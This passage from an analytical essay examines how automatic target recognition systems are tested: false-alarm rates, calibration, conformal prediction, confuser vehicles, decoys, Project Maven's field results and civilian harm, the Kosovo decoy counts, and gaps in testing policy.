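Few testers have that many, so they may instead fit a curve to the scores and read a small Pfa off its tail. Dudgeon warns that real data often have heavier tails than the bell curve, which makes such estimates too low. For example, a bell curve puts about 3 in 100,000 values more than four standard deviations above the mean, whereas Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, puts about 3 in 1,000 there. Dudgeon also reports that Irving and Washburn predicted limits on performance that were loose when compared with a real system on 56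 square kilometers of imagery. They concluded that their model of the background had missed features such as tree lines, shadows and man-made objects.

A system can be more informative if it reports a confidence based on the score instead of only a yes or no. *An informative confidence metric for ATR* shows that systems that seem similar can differ fundamentally in their ability to identify targets with high confidence. Suppose two systems both have a Pd of 0.5 and a Pfa of 0.1, in an area with ten non-targets per target. In the first, every score above the threshold is five times as likely for a target as for a non-target, so its confidence can never exceed 33 percent. In the second, 20 percent of targets but only 0.1 percent of non-targets get a top score. An object with a top score is therefore a target 95 percent of the time, and one that passes the threshold with a lower score is a target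 23 percent of the time. An analyst would much prefer the second system.

Two decades after that work, Richards, in *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*, blamed the continuing neglect of confidence assessment partly on the difficulty of the calculation and partly on a lack of careful thought about what confidence should represent. Richards proposed characterizing a system's behavior in advance, so that only a simple calculation is needed when the system is running. The advance work still needs data on non-targets, so it has the same sampling problems as Pfa.

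### False alarms per square kilometer

Pfa is a share of chips, so it can be calculated only after someone has cut the chips out of the scene. Dudgeon notes that it is hard to say how many separate opportunities for a false alarm a whole radar scene contains. Testers therefore often count false alarms per unit of area. Novak and colleagues did this in 1997 for a complete system, using about 30 square kilometers of terrain at a resolution of 1 meter.

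| After this stage | False alarms | Per km² | Pd |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector | 905 | 30 | 0.95 |
| Discrimination | 30 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Classifier | 3 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

The last rate is based on three false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, that count is compatible with a true rate from 0.02 to 0.29 per square kilometer. The paper mentions a radar planned for the Global Hawk drone that would cover 140,000 square kilometers a day at the same resolution. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer, it would produce 14,000 a day, or about one every six seconds. The range of possible rates gives about 2,900 to 41,000 a day, assuming that all the terrain resembles the 30 square kilometers in the test.

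The false-alarm estimate for an earlier version of the system was based on even less data. In *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) reported about 0.3 false alarms per square kilometer from 5 square kilometers of terrain, or one or two false alarms in total.

These rates cover natural terrain and man-made objects in it, but the test did not add the two confuser vehicles to the scenes. To include them, let D be the number of non-target vehicles per square kilometer and c the share of them that reach the classifier. The total is then

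False alarms per km² = clutter rate + D·c·Pfa

In a separate test, the 1997 system's final classifier accepted 110 of 194 HMMWV images and 11 of 196 M35 images. Suppose there is one such vehicle per square kilometer and 90 percent of them reach the classifier, as the targets did. If they are all M35s, the total false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.15 per square kilometer. If they are all HMMWVs, it rises to 0.61, or about 85,000 false alarms a day for the planned radar. A very low rate measured where there is hardly any traffic can therefore be a poor guide to the rate on a busy road.

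### Choices that make results look better

AUROC does not depend on the ratio of targets to non-targets, so it is convenient for comparing methods but does not show how common false alarms will be in use. A pooled AUROC also hides differences between confusers, because it is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by the number of chips. For example, three types with equal numbers of chips and AUROCs of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70 have a pooled AUROC of 0.89. Listing Pfa at a fixed Pd for each type would show which vehicle causes the most false alarms.

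AUROC also does not measure whether the reported probabilities are right. If a system gives every target a probability of 0.6 and every non-target 0.5, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but taking those probabilities at face value would be badly misleading. *Receiver operating characteristic and confidence error metrics* (2005) therefore analyzes AUROC and confidence error as separate measures. Zelnio, Ross and Bryant likewise reported both for their confuser models.

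Tuning on the test set can make the measured Pfa too low. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true Pfa of 9.2 percent, on 174 independent chips. If the settings' errors are unrelated, the lowest measured Pfa will average about 5 percent by luck alone. Real settings make many of the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with fewer independent chips.

The same goes for Pd. In the 1993 test, Novak and colleagues trained the system on the uncamouflaged targets and set the thresholds so that it accepted all of them. The Pd of 1.00 for these targets therefore doesn't show how the system handles new ones. Pd was 0.70 for camouflaged targets, which were not used in the tuning.

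The choice of confusers can matter more than either kind of tuning. In Novak and colleagues' 1997 work, the finest images would have given a Pfa of 2 percent if the M35 had been the only confuser, and 23 percent if the HMMWV had been. A developer may drop a difficult vehicle for a legitimate reason, such as poor images, and readers can't tell what the result would have been with it. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, by Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, partly addresses this by defining a fixed set of experiments on SAMPLE+, including some meant to encourage robustness to out-of-library confusers. Researchers who follow these experiments can't pick their own confusers, but they all use the same few vehicles, and a method can gradually become adapted to those.

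Dudgeon suggests reporting each rate as a ratio of counts. "16 of 174" takes no more room than "0.092" and lets a reader calculate the interval.

### Calibrated confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the objects to which it assigns a 0.8 probability of being a target should be targets. Researchers measure calibration in many ways. *Confidence Calibration Metrics*, a Sandia survey by Hagopian, Plackowski and colleagues, reviews these metrics and compares some of them on eight stand-in data sets.

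A well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell targets from confusers. For example, if one object in ten is a target, a system that gives every object a 0.1 probability of being a target is perfectly calibrated.

What calibration does offer is trustworthy probabilities for data like those used to calibrate. When only the ratio of non-targets to targets changes, from r₀ to r₁, a simple correction restores them:

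new odds = old odds × r₀/r₁

A confidence of 85 percent at one non-target per target becomes 36 percent at ten. To make this adjustment, the user needs the new ratio but no new images.

No such correction exists for a change in the type of confuser. Suppose Novak and colleagues had calibrated their 1997 matcher with ten M35 trucks per target. At the finest resolution, 86 percent of the objects it declared as targets would have been real targets, so it would report 86 percent confidence. If HMMWVs then replaced the trucks in the same proportion, only 29 percent of its declarations would be correct. The reported confidence would stay at 86 percent, because you can't tell from the declarations alone which vehicle caused them.

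Chakravarthy and colleagues calibrated networks for both closed and open tests using only a little measured data. This is realistic because military users rarely have much measured data, but a small calibration set also contains few vehicles.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee. It turns the output of any classifier into a set of possible labels that contains the true label with probability 1 - ε, where ε is an error probability the user chooses (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*). The guarantee holds only if the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, or are at least exchangeable.

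A version for a single target type works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 chips of T-72s that played no part in training.
2. Compute a misfit score for each, such as its distance from the nearest T-72 template.
3. Compute the same score for the new chip, and count how many of the 99 chips have a score at least as high.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by 100 to get the p-value.
5. Remove "T-72" from the set of possible labels if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

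If the new chip shows a T-72 and is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The score is among the five highest only 5 percent of the time, so the system keeps the correct label at least 95 percent of the time. This holds even if the score is poor or does not follow a bell curve. If the system repeats the procedure for each target type and rejects an object when no label remains, its Pd is at least 0.95.

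This guarantee places no limit on Pfa. Suppose the misfit score is a random number unrelated to the image. A T-72's score is still equally likely to take any rank, so the guarantee holds and the system accepts 95 percent of T-72s. It also accepts 95 percent of trucks, so Pfa is 0.95. If the score instead gives every truck a larger misfit than any T-72, the same guarantee holds, but the system accepts no trucks and Pfa is 0.

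*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats conformal prediction as hypothesis testing, which makes the reason clear. Here the procedure tests the hypothesis that the object is a T-72, and ε limits how often it rejects that hypothesis when it is true. Pfa is the chance of not rejecting it when it is false, which depends on what the object really is. The paper also stresses that conformal prediction builds on an existing predictor rather than solving the prediction problem from scratch. Conformal prediction therefore cannot separate a truck from a tank if the underlying score cannot.

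A developer could instead calibrate on confusers, so that the system declares a target only when an object looks more like a target than at least 95 percent of the calibration confusers did. This guarantees a Pfa of at most about 5 percent for new chips that are exchangeable with the calibration chips. A new chip of a tested truck might qualify if the conditions are the same, but a chip of an untested van does not, however many chips of the truck the developer has. If the vehicle types themselves are exchangeable and three have been tested, there is again a one in four chance that the next type is worse than all of them.

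Exchangeability can fail for targets too. A guarantee calibrated on images of T-72s at a depression angle of 15 degrees does not cover T-72s at 30 degrees, or T-72s with fuel drums if the calibration tanks had none.

### Conformal prediction for unseen classes

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the next object may belong to a class missing from the data. Prediction sets that can contain only labels already seen must miss every new one. If α is the chosen error probability and P(new) is the probability that the next label is new, the probability that such a set contains the true label is at least 1 - α - P(new) and at most 1 - P(new). In one of the paper's examples, half of the next labels are new, so sets designed to be right 90 percent of the time are right at most 50 percent of the time.

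Their solution adds a placeholder, the "joker", that stands for all unseen labels. The method first tests whether the new object's label has already appeared in the data, and includes the joker in the set when the test can't rule out a new label. A set containing "T-72" and the joker means the object may be a T-72 or something new. With the joker, the sets again contain the right answer with probability at least 1 - α, even if the number of possible labels is infinite.

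The guarantee depends on how the examples were collected. Xie and colleagues assume that known and new labels come from one exchangeable stream, so the labels seen so far can be used to estimate how often new ones appear. They connect their test to the Good-Turing estimator, which ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species. Its basic form divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. If a survey of 200 vehicles included 10 types seen only once, the estimated chance that the next vehicle is of a new type would be 5 percent.

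MSTAR violates this assumption badly. Its makers chose a few vehicles and imaged each one hundreds of times, so no type appears only once and the estimated chance of a new type is zero. A representative survey of traffic in the area of use would suit the method much better, provided the vehicles were identified correctly.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers known and unknown objects together. Suppose α is 0.10 and 5 percent of vehicles are of unseen types. A system could give every one of those vehicles a target name without the joker and still be right 90 percent of the time, as long as it made few enough errors on the known types. Its Pfa on unseen types would be 1. The method may do far better, but only a test on unseen types can show it. A user also has to decide whether a set containing both a target name and the joker counts as a declaration or a rejection, since the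 choice affects Pd and Pfa.

### Sequestered tests

*Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* describes a package with public images for development and self-testing and a sequestered set that developers cannot see. The government uses the sequestered set to assess the state of the art and whether a system is ready to move toward use. This prevents developers from tuning on the test images or dropping a confuser that their system often mistakes for a target. It works only if developers get few attempts or little feedback, because they can gradually learn from repeated scores which settings suit the hidden images.

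Keeping a test set hidden does not increase the number of vehicles in it. A hidden set with thousands of chips of two trucks gives a reliable Pfa for those two trucks, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the next exchangeable type will have a higher Pfa than both. The hidden confuser types would also have to be absent from the public portion, or they could become in-library confusers.

The number of confuser types a test needs depends on how rare a weakness the evaluators want to find. Suppose a share b of all confuser types would regularly fool the system, and the evaluators draw K types at random. The chance of missing every such type is (1 - b)^K. If the system rejects all K types, the evaluators can be 95 percent confident that b is below 1 - 0.05^(1/K).

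| Confuser types tested, all rejected | Upper limit on the share of types that fool the system |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 40 civilian types in ATRNet-STAR would support a limit of about 7 percent if they were a random sample of civilian vehicles and the system had not trained on any of them. The calculation does not apply to decoys, because their builders can adapt to the system.

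## Civilian vehicles and decoys in field use

A system that picks out weapons has to find vehicles and then identify which are military. Sandia's bulldozer experiment shows how different those two tasks are. Bray and Erteza give the full counts.

| True object | Called a target | Called clutter |
|---|---:|---:|
| The nine types used in training | 2,912 | 17 |
| D7 bulldozer | 274 | 0 |
| Natural clutter | 5 | 20,320 |

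The paper presents the bulldozer result as a success because the aim was to test whether a network could find "a target vehicle that we did not train for". If detecting a bulldozer counts as correct, the network was right about 99.91 percent of all images. For a system meant to find weapons, however, each detected bulldozer is a false alarm, and the Pfa for the bulldozer is 1. Overall accuracy would still be 98.74 percent, because 86 percent of the test images show natural clutter, and the pooled Pfa for bulldozers and clutter would be only 1.4 percent. A buyer could not tell from either figure that the system accepts every bulldozer.

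The network had only two possible outputs, and a bulldozer looks much more like other vehicles than like a field. Separating military from civilian vehicles is harder. Bray and Erteza point out that a vehicle usually covers only a few hundred pixels of a radar image. That may be enough to distinguish metal from trees but not a bulldozer from a howitzer.

### Sandia's fielded software

Bray and Erteza judge that Sandia's older recognition software had "reasonable vehicle discrimination" but that its clutter rejection was "not good enough". The newer version puts its machine-learning clutter filter between the cuer and the indexer. It also predicts radar images more accurately from computer models of the targets and builds better templates from them.

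Bray and Erteza report that the filter significantly lowers the false-alarm rate, but they give no rate for either version. The filter is unlikely to help much with confusers, since a delivery truck should pass as "vehicle-like". If the identifier then accepted bulldozers at the 9.2 percent rate that Richards measured for the ZSU-23-4, it would declare about 25 of the 274 bulldozer images to be targets.

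Sandia's identification software has flown on a Joint STARS test aircraft and on the F-35. Bray and Erteza rate it at technology readiness level 9, the top of the US scale, which is for systems proven in actual use. The rating is evidence that the software works on real aircraft with real radars, but it doesn't measure how often the software misidentifies an unlisted vehicle as a target.

### Project Maven

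Most public accuracy figures for military recognition systems in use come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel now use the platform, though many may never use its image recognition.

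The table's figures for the Middle East come from *Operationalizing Project Maven* in Trajectory Magazine, and those for Somalia come from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). The figures for the other two places come from an interview in The Wire China with Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven.

| Place | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building, a week into the trial |
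| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10 to 30% |

The results from the Middle East and Somalia may be consistent, despite appearing to conflict, because they may be based on different measures. If software finds 80 of 100 real objects and also marks 100 things that are not there, it has found 80 percent of the objects, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong. None of these accounts defines its measure precisely enough to determine whether the results conflict.

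In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that the early software analyzed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also marked everything in view, and the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it. They returned to it after a specialist helped them adjust it, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

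Accuracy fell sharply in new surroundings, such as the Philippines, where the backgrounds were green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, the software could not recognize tanks or objects in snow, and it could not tell intact tanks from confusers such as tanks with their turrets blown off. The Maven team gathered new satellite images and had its contractors retrain the software, and the detection scores began to recover. General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, had expected such problems. According to IBTimes UK, he told reporters that a real location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, and that the first five days of a deployment were important for refining the software.

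These scores mostly concern missed targets, and none of them is a Pfa for civilian vehicles. Retraining on images of Russian tanks can raise detection while leaving the software just as likely to accept a tractor as a target. The scores are also hard to judge without a human baseline, and Manson says the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it lacked one. In one later comparison, analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent.

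Recognition aboard the weapon itself is less advanced. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition on US drones has not been successful, although the software could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Some planners would accept less reliable recognition at sea because they assume civilian ships would have had time to leave the area before the fighting. Their argument depends on a lower ratio of non-targets to targets, since the software would be no better at telling a destroyer from a freighter.

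### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019, a US strike in Syria hit a civilian vehicle that software had detected but people had to identify. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The three men inside were farm laborers returning home from an olive press. Two died, and the third lost an arm.

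The software did find a vehicle, so its answer was correct by the standard of the bulldozer experiment. People decided that the vehicle was a threat. The account does not establish whether Maven also labeled it hostile, or whether the commander would have attacked without the detection.

No official finding settles the matter. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. A companion article, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), adds that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is still classified, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. It also finds no evidence that introducing Maven reduced civilian harm, and reports that civilian deaths rose. That rise alone doesn't show that software misidentification caused it, because the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

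People also make such errors without software. A US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, and Kraus notes that Maven played no part in it. A member of the Maven team argued that better software would have saved the civilians, but nobody has tested that claim.

### Why decoys are different

Decoys are built to resemble targets, and a builder can keep improving a decoy until its score passes the system's threshold. Limiting open space risk, the risk of accepting inputs far from the known classes, offers little protection because a good decoy's features are close to those of real targets.

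If a decoy perfectly copies everything the sensor measures, target images and decoy images have the same distribution. The ratio of their densities, p(x)/u(x), then equals 1 everywhere, and no score can separate them. Any rule that accepts 90 percent of tanks also accepts 90 percent of decoys, and making the rule stricter rejects more of both at the same rate.

A matcher has to tolerate variation among real tanks, so a decoy can pass as one without being a close copy. Suppose the matcher's misfit scores for real tanks follow a standard normal distribution, and it accepts scores below 1.64, which covers 95 percent of real tank images. If a decoy's scores average 1.64 with the same spread, its typical image fits worse than 95 percent of real tank images, but the matcher still accepts half of the decoy's images.

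A decoy only has to match what the sensor would record from the real vehicle. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two Russian decoy drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which makes a small object return a strong echo by sending radar waves back toward their source. The echo is close enough to that of an armed Shahed drone for defenders to treat the decoy as a threat, though a camera at close range might show the difference. An inflatable tank, by contrast, may look right in a photograph but lack the metal plates and corners that dominate a real tank's radar image.

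Once defenders capture a decoy, they can add its images to the training data, making it an in-library confuser. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, suggests that a new fake signature may work only during "a window of first exposure". After that, a system trained on confirmed examples can label it as fake. The builder can then change the design, so a low Pfa on last year's decoys may not hold for new ones.

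### Decoys in Ukraine

Russia uses decoys in the air and on the ground. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in some Russian swarms. This is a share of the drones launched, so it does not show how many decoys the defenders mistook for armed drones or whether operators or software identified the drones.

Decoy drones show why false alarms matter. Maurin estimates that a decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires such interceptors at everything in a swarm that is half decoys wastes half of them. Ukraine has responded partly with cheaper weapons, such as the Sting interceptor drone, which costs about $2,500. At that price, shooting down a decoy can cost less than building one, so correctly rejecting decoys matters less.

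Russia uses inflatable decoys of tanks, aircraft and air-defense systems, some of them from China, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that the Chinese supply is growing and that the decoys are meant to attract Ukrainian drones. Neither report establishes how often the decoys succeed.

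Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes how human drone operators came across dummy launchers in December 2026. Russian forces had put them in plain view near much better hidden real equipment. The operators' video is good evidence of the tactic, but cases that operators recognize and publicize are a biased sample, because a decoy that fooled everyone would probably be recorded as a destroyed launcher.

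Some reports say that the decoys are aimed at software. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes fake air-defense positions along roads in occupied territory. The Ukrainian news report *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (УНН, 2026) says that Russian forces are using the mannequins to distract drones with machine vision. This claim concerns Russian intentions and does not show that any drone's software mistook a mannequin for a soldier.

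Maurin likewise describes any effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not something observed. The January 2025 deception that Maurin took part in was a fake radio call that prompted Russian soldiers to check a trench. Maurin argues that even a decoy the system rejects may take up some of the attention of the defender's analysts, but this is also a hypothesis. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* highlights software that detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, but detection time doesn't indicate the probability of false alarm (Pfa).

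### Claimed and confirmed hits in Kosovo

The best public count of mistaken attacks on decoys is much older and concerns human judgment. It comes from NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which aircrews identified and attacked Yugoslav ground vehicles. Afterward, NATO sent 35 experts to examine 429 locations and interview witnesses. The Independent gives their findings for 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled artillery.

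| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---:|
| Destroyed vehicle confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by multiple sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Total | 181 |

Without the duplicates, 162 strikes remain, of which 9, or about 6 percent, hit decoys. If every unconfirmed strike had also hit a decoy, the share would be 43 percent. The true share is probably between the two, provided that the 93 confirmed hits are correct.

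Even an exact figure would be the share of attacked objects that were decoys, not a Pfa. Calculating a Pfa would require the number of decoys that aircrews saw and left alone. The table also has no category for civilian vehicles, so the count cannot be used to determine how often crews mistook them for tanks.

The count of 93 hits was disputed. According to *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Newsweek* reported in May 2000 that NATO had destroyed only 14 tanks, relying on a draft from August 1999. *True Blue*, in the same magazine, objected that the draft came from a group studying the effects of munitions by examining equipment still in Kosovo. That group would miss any damaged vehicle the Yugoslav army had taken away. General John Corley, who led the assessment, said that armies routinely clear a battlefield after fighting.

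A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine replied that Corley's team had originally made a case for only 77 hits and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes, first logged as repeat hits, as separate kills. The result depends heavily on the standard of proof. Counting only wreckage gives a low figure because vehicles can disappear, while relying on aircrew reports gives a high one because crews can hit the same vehicle twice. Anyone checking software-selected targets in a war would face the same difficulty.

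### Heat, motion and several looks

A decoy that copies one property of a target may lack others, so extra measurements can help. Heat can help distinguish a tank from an inflatable decoy, because a running engine is warm and an empty inflatable usually isn't. But a tank parked overnight may also be cold, and a builder can put a heater in the decoy. Heat is even less useful for ruling out civilian vehicles, whose engines also run warm. In the DSIAC tests of Safaei and colleagues, the network was no better at rejecting unknown vehicle types in infrared than in visible light when images from all distances were combined.

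Motion has similar limits. It rules out the simplest decoys, such as inflatable tanks, which can't drive. But it doesn't rule out civilian traffic like the vehicle at Barisha, which was being driven home. Requiring movement would also make a system ignore parked launchers, which can be among the most valuable targets.

Combining sensors works best when their errors are independent. Suppose a radar system accepts 50 percent of decoys and a thermal camera accepts 20 percent. If their errors are independent and the system declares a target only when both agree, it accepts 10 percent of decoys. The same rule also reduces detection of real targets. If each sensor detects 90 percent of them, the combined system detects only 81 percent. Decoy builders can also remove much of the benefit by adding both a radar reflector and a heater.

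The Kosovo assessment is evidence that a second source can help check strikes, at least after the fact. NATO's experts could find support for only 93 of the 162 separate strikes, even with time to visit the sites. In combat, the Maven Smart System draws on about 179 data feeds, according to Bateman and Manson. The number of feeds does not measure how many false identifications are prevented by combining them, and several feeds may repeat the same error if they depend on the same image.

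Repeated looks mainly reduce random errors, such as the flicker in Maven's early software. If a system wrongly accepts a truck in a random 20 percent of frames, requiring three acceptances in a row reduces the rate to 0.8 percent. If it accepts the truck because the truck resembles a target from that side, it will probably accept it in all three frames. A look from another direction should help more, particularly with radar, because the bright points in the image change with angle and a decoy would have to imitate all the changes.

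An object's surroundings are also a clue to whether it is real. After the reports of dummy launchers in plain view, a Ukrainian analyst might reasonably distrust any launcher that nobody has tried to hide. Russian forces could take advantage of this by leaving a real launcher in the open.

### Testing policy

US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson calls this wording vague and says it implies supervision more than human decision-making. The phrase sets no maximum false-alarm probability and does not specify which unlisted vehicles or decoys a recognition system must reject in a test.

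According to Manson, the Pentagon's push to adopt AI faster does include a testing requirement, but the public needs concrete examples of that testing. Manson also wants to know when commanders have decided not to rely on an algorithm. The question matters for US allies too, since NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. A test requirement that covered unlisted objects would have to state how many types of confuser and decoy the test must include that the developers have not seen, and what Pfa is acceptable for each type at a given Pd.

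Human review can make up for a classifier's weak rejection of unknown objects only if the reviewer checks what each object is. Kraus describes an officer who approved Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." During the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps passed along as many as 267 Maven-assisted targets in a day. Reviewers who work at that pace from the same image the software used may catch a mislabeled tractor but are much less likely to catch a good decoy.
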